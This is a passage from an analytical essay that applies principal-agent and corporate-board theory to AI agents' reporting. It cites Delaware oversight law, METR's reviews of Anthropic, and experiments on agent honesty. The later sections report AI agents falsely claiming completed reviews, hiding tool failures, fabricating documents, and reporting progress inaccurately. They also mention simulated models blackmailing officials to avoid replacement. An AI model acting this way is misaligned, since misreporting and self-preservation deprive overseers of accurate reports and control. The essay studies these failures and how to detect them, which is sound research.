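Public evidence cannot show whether Altman told this board less because it was tough. Several of the alleged omissions date from 2022, when the board still had the directors whom Sutskever considered friendly to Altman, which suggests that a milder board would not have heard everything either. A board that asked for documents more often would probably have learned more, and might also have discovered earlier that some of its suspicions were wrong.

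The threat of dismissal also limited what the directors learned just before their most important decision. They expected Altman to fight their inquiry, so they kept it secret and could not ask him about the accusations.

### What Delaware law expects directors to know

Section 141 protects directors who rely on an officer's report only if they do so in good faith and reasonably believe that the subject is within the officer's competence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused this protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. The chief executive had spoken for 20 minutes and given them no papers, and they had not asked how he arrived at the price.

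That ruling concerned a decision in front of the board, but another line of cases deals with problems that never reach it. These cases are named after Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that gives them information about whether the company is obeying the law. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed the rule in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors are liable if they don't try to create such a system, or if they have one and consciously ignore the information it provides. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and they rarely succeed.

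*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) gave the rule more force. Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes only ice cream, had to recall all its products in 2015 after listeria contamination. Three people died. According to the shareholders' complaint, managers had received several reports of contamination in the previous two years, but none appeared in the board's minutes. The board had no food-safety committee, no rule requiring managers to report on food safety and no regular time to discuss it. Blue Bell's lawyers pointed out that managers had discussed general operations with the board and that the company had food-safety manuals. The court replied, in effect, that neither was a system for informing the directors about the one risk that could destroy the business.

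The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but at their own discretion. According to the complaint, after the first crash the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a publicity problem. The court let the case proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

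In both cases, the judges were deciding whether the lawsuits could continue, so they took the shareholders' allegations as true, and no trial tested them. The rulings still make clear that a board can trust what managers report about a critical risk but cannot let them decide whether to report on it at all.

The Caremark rule is mostly about observability. It requires directors to arrange to receive information but barely limits their freedom to let the chief executive decide, so a friendly board can fully comply. The rule also makes silence informative, as in Milgrom's argument, because directors can see when a quarterly agenda lists nothing under "food safety".

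In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting serious warnings to the board. Officers who conceal such warnings can now be held liable. Adams and Ferreira thought this kind of penalty would be hard to enforce, but it is easier when an email proves that the officer knew.

The rules have side effects. Shareholders' lawyers usually build these cases from board minutes, so company lawyers have good reason to make sure the minutes mention every major risk. A board can then have an impressive record of safety presentations that nobody questioned. More reports also make board packs longer.

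### Channels that bypass the chief executive

The law can require a board to have sources of information, but someone still has to supply the information. Large companies have several sources that are supposed to be independent of the chief executive.

Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and accounts. The usual advice is that their head should answer to the board's audit committee, even if an executive approves the department's expenses. This reporting line mattered at WorldCom, an American telephone company. In 2002, its head of internal audit, Cynthia Cooper, found that the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which made profits look higher. She reported to both the audit committee and the chief financial officer, who asked her to postpone the work. She took it to the committee's chairman instead, and the board dismissed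 the chief financial officer within weeks.

Outside auditors have more distance from managers but can have financial reasons to keep them happy. In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client, partly because of Fastow's partnerships. When Andersen's representatives met the audit committee a week later, they apparently did not mention these concerns.

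In direct response, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the audit committee, not management, the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also required audit committees to give employees a confidential, anonymous way to report accounting problems. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, had no such route in August 2001. She sent her warning about the partnerships to the chairman, Kenneth Lay, who referred it to a law firm that had worked on some of the deals. The firm advised that no wider investigation was necessary.

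Employees' reports are often the most valuable source of information. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 fraud cases, most of them committed by employees against their own organisations. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, internal audit 14% and outside auditors 3%. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies, which are closer to Enron's. Among those with an identified inside or outside source, employees revealed 17% and auditors 10%. Neither count includes undiscovered frauds.

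Dyck and colleagues also found that, of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. An anonymous reporting line reduces that risk without changing how readily the board overrules anyone. OpenAI's new board added one in March 2024, among the changes it announced after the WilmerHale review. Whether employees use it depends on whether they believe the directors will act, which Sutskever also worried about.

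All of these channels work best on questions with a definite answer, such as whether an invoice is real or whether a test found listeria. None of them would reliably have picked up the news about the pump company's customer, because the chief executive heard it at dinner, which broke no rule and left nothing for an auditor to find.

### Reviewers who depend on the company's own data

Outside reviewers of AI companies, like corporate directors, depend on management for information, but they lack directors' powers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent much of 2026 assessing risk reports and models from Anthropic. Anthropic supplied most of the facts. METR could not overrule the company or dismiss anyone, so its influence came from what it published.

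The terms varied from one review to the next. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. METR criticised a staff survey for faults including its small sample and imprecise questions. The report also relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR had seen some of this evidence only through other work with Anthropic.

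METR (2026) evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, working mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, the company's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one Anthropic employee. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto that review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

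#### The November assessment

METR had far more information for its next project, which asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with internal performance data, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic calls its new arrangement with METR "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company says it cannot publish everything because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

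The team still depended on Anthropic. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that the company could decline individual requests, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the comparison included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

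Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to withhold information that could help competitors go faster. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow progress down, which is very important for judging what happens next.

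METR knows much more about Anthropic than it did in the spring, but the public depends on METR's account almost as directors depend on a chief executive's. METR has less reason than a chief executive to slant its account.

#### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, the public version of the company's August risk report put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

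The number matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. From the published version, she thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

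The company was thus franker with a reviewer who had promised confidentiality than with the public. The friendly-board theory would predict this if public statements are more likely to bring unwelcome consequences. A wish to protect trade secrets would also explain it, and the public wording was not false by the company's own central estimate. Two versions of a single company's report are not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

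It is also unclear whether a tougher reviewer would learn more. Anthropic could stop inviting METR in, which gives METR a reason to be careful with the relationship, much as a friendly director might be. Yet METR publicly criticised the February report and still had better access by autumn. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. A subpoena would reach documents that Anthropic would rather keep private, but employees who expect one may write less down and say less in interviews.

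## Which assumptions of the board model fit an AI agent

METR's reviewers depended on what people at Anthropic told them, whereas someone who gives a job to an AI agent depends on the agent's own report. The friendly-board theory could help predict when such a report will leave out bad news, but only if its assumptions about chief executives also hold for AI agents.

Suppose a company asks an agent to read 200 supplier contracts and list every clause that lets a supplier raise prices. The agent reads 160 contracts, skips 40 and writes a summary that lists eight clauses but doesn't mention the skipped contracts.

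Researchers disagree about how well models of human agents apply to AI agents. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that the models apply directly whenever an agent knows things its supervisor doesn't and may have different goals. They include cases where one AI model hands out subtasks to others. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) uses economics and the common law of agency to describe the problems AI agents create, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on them.

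Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, are more sceptical of the models themselves. They were replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who thought agency research counted against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of how AI systems might gradually gain influence at humanity's expense. Hanson reasoned that the account required enormous agency rents (the benefits agents keep because nobody can supervise them perfectly), whereas economists usually find modest ones. Carlier and Davidson answered that the worst losses in the account come later, when AI systems use the influence they have built up, and that models of delegation don't cover this stage. They also warned that the models' results depend heavily on their details, so a result about chief executives may not apply to AI agents if even one assumption fails.

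### What the agent knows that the overseer does not

The assumption that a supervisor depends on information from those it supervises fits AI agents well. As Rauba and colleagues point out, an agent reads material that its supervisor hasn't seen, and its calculations are very hard to interpret, even for someone who can inspect every number in the model. The reasoning it writes down may not be how it reached its answer. A human supervisor also has limited time to check the work, since delegation is pointless if checking takes longer than doing the work. An AI supervisor can read faster, but it can take in only a limited amount of text at once and tends to miss information in long documents.

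The pump company's chief executive heard about the customer at a dinner that left no record, but the transcript shows which contracts the agent opened. The overseer could therefore learn much of the missing information by reading the transcript. So c, the chance that only the agent knows the important fact, depends partly on how much of the transcript the overseer reads.

It is harder to tell what the agent knows. Kolt notes that the common law requires human agents to make reasonable efforts to pass on facts that they know, or should know, their principal would want. The transcript can show that the agent never opened file 173, but not whether anything in the model registered the gap when it wrote the summary. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) stresses that a lack of information can cause trouble even when principal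 and agent want the same thing. For example, an agent might have lost its place in the list and skipped the files by accident.

The overseer may also not know what to look for. Most economic models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson object that this assumption excludes the case in which an AI does something harmful that nobody had thought of. For example, the company might think to check for skipped contracts, but not for contracts that the agent had edited to make them easier to process. A commenter on their essay replied that employers often don't know what their workers can do, so economists would already have modelled this if it explained many real failures.

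### Whether the agent loses anything when overruled

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive withholds information only if they value control so much that the added risk of losing it outweighs the benefit of better advice. Wanting a slightly different project than the board does is not enough. A chief executive who places no value on control tells even the strictest board everything. The model therefore predicts that an AI agent will withhold information only if it behaves as though it valued control.

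Kolt describes the evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests as limited but growing, and points out that money and reputation don't motivate them by default. Developers could try to make an agent care about its own resources so that fines would work, but Kolt cites Matthew Oliver's objection that this would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve.

Rauba and colleagues put more weight on simulations by Lynch and colleagues, in which AI models sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. The stakes in those simulations were much higher than having a contract review sent back. An agent that strongly values its continued operation might still care very little whether one summary is approved.

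A model's stated preferences are also a poor guide to b. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes on subjects such as animals and government policy. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing, so the preferences looked consistent, but they did not work as incentives for the models' behaviour. The paper did not cover preferences about a model's own control over a task, so b could still be large, but researchers would have to measure it from behaviour.

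Control may be useful to an agent for other reasons. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats future permissions as a reward, because an agent's current behaviour can determine which tools it may use later. The prospect of future permissions could motivate an agent that pursues a goal across many tasks, but it is less likely to matter to one that starts each task with no memory of the last.

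### Whether the agent gains from advice

The chief executive confides in the board because its advice is useful. An agent reading contracts may also need advice, for example on whether a clause that ties prices to inflation counts as a price increase. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models this kind of exchange. In its game, only the human knows what she wants, only the AI knows how good its proposal is, and the AI chooses whether to defer to her. Kolt adds that agents designed to be uncertain about their principal's goals are more likely to ask.

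The assumption that disclosure brings help fits an AI agent best while it is still working. If the agent reports halfway through a task that 40 files won't open, the company can supply a password. If it first admits this in its final summary, it is too late to get help with that task, and the company may reject the work. A chief executive who confides in the board gets advice along with a greater risk of interference, but an agent writing a final report may face only the risk. If the theory applies to agents at all, we should expect them to be more candid when they ask questions than when they report results.

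An overseer's advice is also worth less if the agent is much more capable than the overseer. Such an overseer would gain nothing by being friendlier, just as a board gains nothing from friendliness if its advice is useless. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively for economic models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent and found only two.

### Whether the agent chooses what to disclose

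In the board model, the chief executive predicts what will happen if the board hears the news. An AI agent could leave 40 files out of its summary without making any such prediction. If training often rewarded summaries that sounded complete, the agent may have learned to write them whether or not the work was complete. That habit could cause the omission even if the agent neither wanted control nor expected a penalty.

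*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) accepts the economists' vocabulary of delegation but rejects the assumption that the agent has interests of its own. It instead assumes that the agent has inherited or developed dispositions that differ from what the overseer asked for. Kolt similarly argues that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, whereas incentives are designed to correct a lack of motivation.

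Rauba and colleagues disagree. They argue that if an agent has a goal its principal doesn't share, has private information and knows it is being overseen, then scheming, or secretly pursuing that goal, is a rational response to imperfect monitoring. Their argument doesn't establish how many misleading reports come from such agents.

An agent may also have reason to hide something even if it doesn't value control for its own sake. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a designer who tests an AI model and then decides what it may do. A capable model can deliberately do badly on the test, but a weak one can't fake abilities it lacks. If more capable models are also better aligned, testing works as well as if the designer knew everything about them. If they are worse aligned, testing reveals nothing useful, and the designer does best to give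 every model the same permissions. The chief executive in the board model reveals a fact about the company, whereas the AI model reveals something about itself that the designer can use to restrict it.

#### The objection from unstable preferences

All these models assume that the agent has stable preferences, but AI agents may not. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that language models' choices change with how the options are presented, and concluded that a model can reason well without having stable preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. The models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across contexts, but how much of one outcome they would trade for another changed by large factors.

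Rauba and colleagues reply that economists assume rationality as a simplification, and that the assumption suits AI agents better than people because developers explicitly train agents to optimise an objective. This is not a strong reply, because a model may not end up pursuing the objective it was trained on. Bergemann and colleagues concede that AI preferences are opaque by-products of training. They need only assume that an agent behaves coherently enough to be described as if it were maximising something, and they expect commercial pressure to make future models more coherent. They also allow preferences to depend on the agent's instructions.

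Under the second reply, the method still works, but its results apply more narrowly. An agent that becomes less candid under a strict overseer when it reviews contracts may not do so when it writes software. The size of b is especially doubtful, because b measures how much of one thing the agent would give up for another, and *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found such tradeoffs unstable.

### Whether a better-informed overseer intervenes more

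Directors in the board model become more eager to take over once they hear the chief executive's news. Similarly, the company in the example would probably send the work back if it learned about the 40 files.

Data from real users are less clear. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users may have learned to recognise trouble. But they also approved fewer actions one by one, so some of their interruptions probably replaced refusals they would otherwise have made before the agent acted. They may also have set harder tasks.

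Overseers also decide in advance how much to find out. Baum and colleagues give the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Reviewing each message would defeat the purpose, so they propose that the user set rules in advance, specify when the secretary must ask permission, and inspect the logs afterwards. An overseer who reads the logs a week later may be very well informed but unable to take back an email that the secretary has sent.

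### Whether the overseer can promise restraint

Baldenius and colleagues found that chief executives tell boards more when boards can commit to restraint, but boards find it hard to make that promise. An AI agent's overseer can set binding limits on the agent, because software can enforce the agent's permissions. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the designer commits to such rules in advance, as does Tian.

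Holding the overseer to its promises is harder. The company could tell the agent that it will accept an honest but incomplete review, then reject the review. The agent can't check whether the promise is sincere, and may not remember whether the company kept the last one. Carlier and Davidson note that most economic models rely on courts to enforce contracts. A commenter on their essay suggested that the real contract with an AI is the motivation its developers give it, which no court needs to enforce.

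If that is right, an AI developer can adjust the agent itself, whereas shareholders in the friendly-board theory can adjust only the board, because the theory takes the chief executive's preferences as given. If training never penalized the agent for reporting that its work was incomplete, the agent might report this without relying on anyone's promise.

### What the overseer learns about the skipped files

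From the summary alone, the company learns of eight clauses, and a reader would assume that the agent had read all 200 contracts. It read only 160, finding an average of one clause per 20 contracts, so the 40 it skipped probably contain about two more if they are similar. They may contain many more if the agent skipped the longest contracts. Requiring every summary to state how many files the agent read would help, because an agent that skipped files would then have to admit it, make a false statement or leave an obvious blank.

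The company could also pick some files at random and check whether the transcript shows the agent opening them. With 40 of the 200 skipped, the chance of picking at least one skipped file is 68% in a sample of five, 90% in a sample of ten and 99% in a sample of 20. Small omissions are much harder to catch. If the agent had skipped only two files, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them just 19% of the time.

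A simple program can answer this question by searching the whole transcript and counting the files opened, so the company doesn't need a sample. But the count doesn't show whether the agent read the contracts carefully. To test that, the company can give 20 of them to a second agent and compare the results. By contrast, a board can't make its chief executive negotiate the same acquisition twice. Repeating the work is a weaker check if both agents use the same model, since they may miss the same clauses.

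Suppose the company rejects every incomplete review. An agent that can read the other 40 files then has good reason to read them. But if the files are locked and nobody will supply the password, the agent can get its review accepted only by falsely claiming to have read them.

Suppose training awards one point for an accepted summary and none for a rejected one, and the company checks ten files each time. An honest report on locked files earns zero. A false claim to have read all 200 escapes detection about 10% of the time, so it earns 0.1 points on average. Training would therefore favour the false claim, because a detected false claim earns zero, the same as an honest report. Deducting more than about 0.11 points for each detected false claim would reverse this. Giving half a point for an honest partial review would also reverse it, and finishing all 200 files would still earn the most.

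If training repeatedly rewards one kind of report more than another, an AI agent can learn to produce that kind without ever predicting what the overseer will do. Incentives can therefore shape its reports even if Baum and colleagues are right that it has no interests of its own.

### What each kind of scrutiny should do

An overseer can run the same contract review hundreds of times and change one rule at a time, so researchers can separate three effects that usually occur together in a boardroom.

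Letting an overseer see more of an agent's work should not make the agent less candid. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the condition for disclosure doesn't depend on c, the chance that the board finds things out for itself, so a chief executive who alone knows something is equally willing to share it whether c is high or low. An agent that responds to the risk of being caught should report more accurately, while one that reports from habit should report as before, although the overseer will catch more of its errors. If an agent became less candid merely because its overseer read more of the transcript, that would contradict the theory, unless the agent expected rejections or penalties to follow.

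An overseer could overrule the agent more often, by sending back more work or changing more of its plans, while honest and misleading reports still scored equally well. The agent's candor should then fall only if it behaves as though it valued control. Any fall should be smaller where the overseer's advice is more useful, such as when the agent asks questions midway through a task. If candor doesn't change, b is probably small, and the overseer would gain no information by becoming friendlier and giving up its veto.

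**A stronger incentive against honesty.** An agent should be less candid if its training or instructions favour reports that the overseer accepts, even if it places no value on control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. This could discourage honesty if the agent's own reports count as evidence of reliability. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) models the conflict between giving accurate reports and using those reports to win autonomy. For example, an agent that is 70% sure of its work has a reason to overstate its confidence if it needs to be 80% sure to proceed without approval.

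The timing of a change in an agent's candour would help to show its cause. An agent that weighs consequences should become less candid as soon as its instructions say that the overseer will penalise bad news, whereas one that is candid out of habit should change little until it has been trained further under the new rule.

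## Experiments on what AI agents report and what makes them less candid

The agent that skips 40 of 200 supplier contracts without saying so is hypothetical, but researchers have caught real AI agents doing much the same thing hundreds of times. They can use an agent's transcript to compare what it did with what it told its overseer, a comparison that economists who study boards can almost never make for managers. Most of these experiments measure how often agents' reports are misleading. A few also change the agent's circumstances to see whether its reports become more or less accurate.

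### Reviews that agents left unfinished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files. One job was to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and another was to check a set of mathematical proofs. The other three were software reviews, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The test, OverclaimBench, measures overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is overclaiming, whatever its motives and even if its conclusions are right.

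The jobs were long but possible. The files were short enough for every model to read at once, and all the tools worked. The instructions put no pressure on the agent and included a request to explain what its review had covered. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A program then counted a file as covered if the agent, or another agent working for it, had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents failed to cover every file in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They admitted the gap in 152 of those runs. In 409 they claimed a complete review, and in 213 they neither mentioned the gap nor explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading, and together they account for 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

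In this test, a user who trusted every report that didn't mention a gap would be right only 37% of the time, because 366 such reports would come from complete reviews and 622 from incomplete ones. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material also claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the claim was little help in judging how much an agent had read.

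The models misled in different ways. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 either admitted a gap (25 runs) or falsely claimed to have read everything (36 runs), and never left the gap out. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims but failed to mention gaps in 54 runs. An overseer would rate Grok-4.6 the most honest of the twelve models by checking only for false statements, but Opus 5 by checking only for omissions. When both are counted, misleading reports made up 59% of incomplete runs for Opus 5, the lowest rate, and 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the highest.

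The researchers had planted one to four defects in the files for each job, and agents missed more of them when their reviews had gaps. Agents that covered every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because they were often working on the mathematical proofs, where defects were hard to find. Their readers at least knew to keep looking, but an overseer who judged agents only by the number of defects they found would have marked down the agents that admitted gaps.

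In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six of the models to hand parts of the review to other agents or forbade them to. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, delegation made the Claude models' reports misleading more often, and left the GPT models' reports misleading nearly every time. An agent that delegates depends on what its helpers tell it, as a board depends on what its chief executive tells it. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

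These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead people in everyday work. The researchers used large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models. Another AI model judged whether each report admitted a gap, and could have made mistakes. But a program counted the files, so there is little doubt that the agents left most of the reviews unfinished.

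### Jobs that agents could not do

An agent that skips files could have read them, but a chief executive often has to report a failure that nobody can now fix. Researchers have built tests that more closely resemble the chief executive's situation.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing. The title comes from research on employees who hide failures from their bosses. In the simplest tasks, the agent had to answer a question from a file that its tools could not open. In an average of 62.5% of cases, models gave an answer without mentioning the problem or where the answer really came from. In other tasks, the right file was unreadable but a similarly named one was in the same folder, and agents used the substitute without saying so 54% of the time.

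In the most serious cases, agents had to download a document that did not exist, and in 45% of these tasks they wrote a fake version and passed it off as the original. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the document was made up, so agents made up documents in more than 45% of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 never passed off a fake in these tasks, possibly because OpenAI had trained it against deception. But it hid its failure to open a file in 62.5% of the simplest tasks, the same as the average.

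A false report is less serious if the agent never noticed the problem. Some of the transcripts recorded messages such as "No results found!" just before a confident answer, so the information had at least reached the model. *AgentDecept* (2026), a newer test of agents under pressure, counts an omission as concealment only if the transcript shows that the model already had the missing fact when it wrote the report.

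How clearly a tool signals that it has failed can greatly affect a model's candor. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call a tool that returned nothing usable. Of 688 responses in the main test, 97 (14.1%) were dishonest, meaning that the model either gave a value it didn't have or blamed a restriction that didn't exist.

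None of the responses was dishonest when the tool reported an error, but 45% were when it reported success and replaced the value with the word "REDACTED". This suggests that many of the false reports may have occurred because the model didn't recognise that anything was wrong. The friendly-board theory doesn't help in such cases, because a milder overseer can't get an agent to disclose a problem it hasn't noticed.

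However, the broken tools in Guo and colleagues' study did return error messages, and agents still hid the failures. The kind of question may explain the difference. An agent can't guess the balance of a fictional account, but when it can't open a file, it may still be able to give a plausible answer from general knowledge. Many of the study's tasks also required an answer in a fixed form, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem.

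### A place for bad news in the report

Guo and colleagues removed those fixed formats for three models that often hid failures. The share of tasks in which the model hid the problem fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. Companies often require fixed formats so that other software can read an agent's answers, but a format with no field for failure can make those answers less honest.

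Sethi and colleagues added such a field by telling Gemini to begin every answer with a line giving the status of the retrieval, OK or FAILED, and to write FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6, or from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the tool's result, without giving it a way to report failure, left 6.5% of responses dishonest. When the researchers added the status line to the standard instructions of three popular tools for building agents, dishonesty fell by 52% to 78%.

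This remedy takes little effort and doesn't require the overseer to become milder. It is similar to a board's rule that every acquisition proposal must include a customer survey.

But the tool failed in every case in the test, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have looked perfectly honest. Before relying on the status line, a company would need to check that the model still writes OK when the tool works.

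Sometimes an agent has no chance to explain itself. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that had to choose between conflicting guidance from their memory and from written procedures. In 89% of 1,383 runs, they did not disclose the conflict. Most of these failures to disclose came from runs in which the agent acted by calling a tool, and 98.8% of those tool calls came with no text, so the agents may not have been deliberately concealing anything. Instructing one model on how to settle such conflicts made it follow the rules more often but mention the conflict less often.

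An agent can also write down a problem where the user won't see it. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes two agents helping a customer cancel an item in an online order, when the system could cancel only the whole order. The agent without a private notepad told the customer about this limit. The agent that had to use a notepad recorded the limit there, left it out of its reply and asked the customer to confirm. This is a single example, but it shows why an overseer might read the transcript even when the agent seems to have understood the task.

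OverclaimBench shows that asking for bad news may not be enough in a long job. Its instructions asked agents to describe what they had covered, and most of the agents with gaps still gave misleading reports. A single failed lookup is simple to report, but an accurate account of a long review requires the agent to keep track of dozens of files. Asking the agent exactly how many files it opened might work better than asking for a description.

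### Reports that understate progress

If agents misreported only to look successful, their mistakes should nearly always be in their favour. Reports made during a task don't fit this pattern well.

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service jobs for a telephone company. The agent had to end each message to the customer with a tag showing whether it was gathering information, ready to act, partway through the work or finished. The researchers compared each tag with the actual state of the simulated system.

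OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported the right stage more than 90% of the time before they changed anything and almost 90% of the time after they had finished, but only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle of the job. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage, and the rest marked the job as finished too soon.

Newer models made a different mistake. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 chose the right tag at least 74% of the time in the middle of a job, but only 48% to 64% of the time once it was finished. (GPT-6 Astra's figures ignore extra formatting that broke the rules for the tag.) When these three tagged a finished job wrongly, they always named an earlier stage. Describing finished work as unfinished would do little to win approval. The models may have treated a job as unfinished until the customer confirmed that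 the problem was solved.

The same models could still be too optimistic in other circumstances. In scripted tests on nine models, Wang and colleagues took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was just as unfinished as before, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. Some agents may have been reporting only that their own part was over. An overseer can avoid this ambiguity by asking separately whether the agent has stopped and whether the whole job is done.

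Requiring progress reports may also lead agents to complete fewer tasks. In another test, agents that had to declare their progress with a special marker had a completion rate 13 percentage points lower than agents whose sessions ended when they stopped calling tools. About 23% of the first group's sessions ended because the marker was missing. The two groups had different instructions, so the reporting requirement may not explain the whole difference.

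### Rewards, threats and weak checking

Researchers can test what makes agents less candid by changing one part of a task and keeping the rest the same. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one contains a routine instruction and the other contains a passage that might tempt the agent to deceive. The benchmark takes its four kinds of temptation from theories of why people commit fraud.

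| Condition | What the passage introduces | How it might look in the contract review |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | A bad consequence to avoid | The company will replace the agent if the review is late |
| Incentive | A benefit to gain | The agent that finishes the most reviews will get more work |
| Opportunity | A weakness in checking | Nobody can see which contracts the agent opened |
| Conflict | Two aims that are hard to reconcile | The review must be accurate but must also confirm last year's findings |

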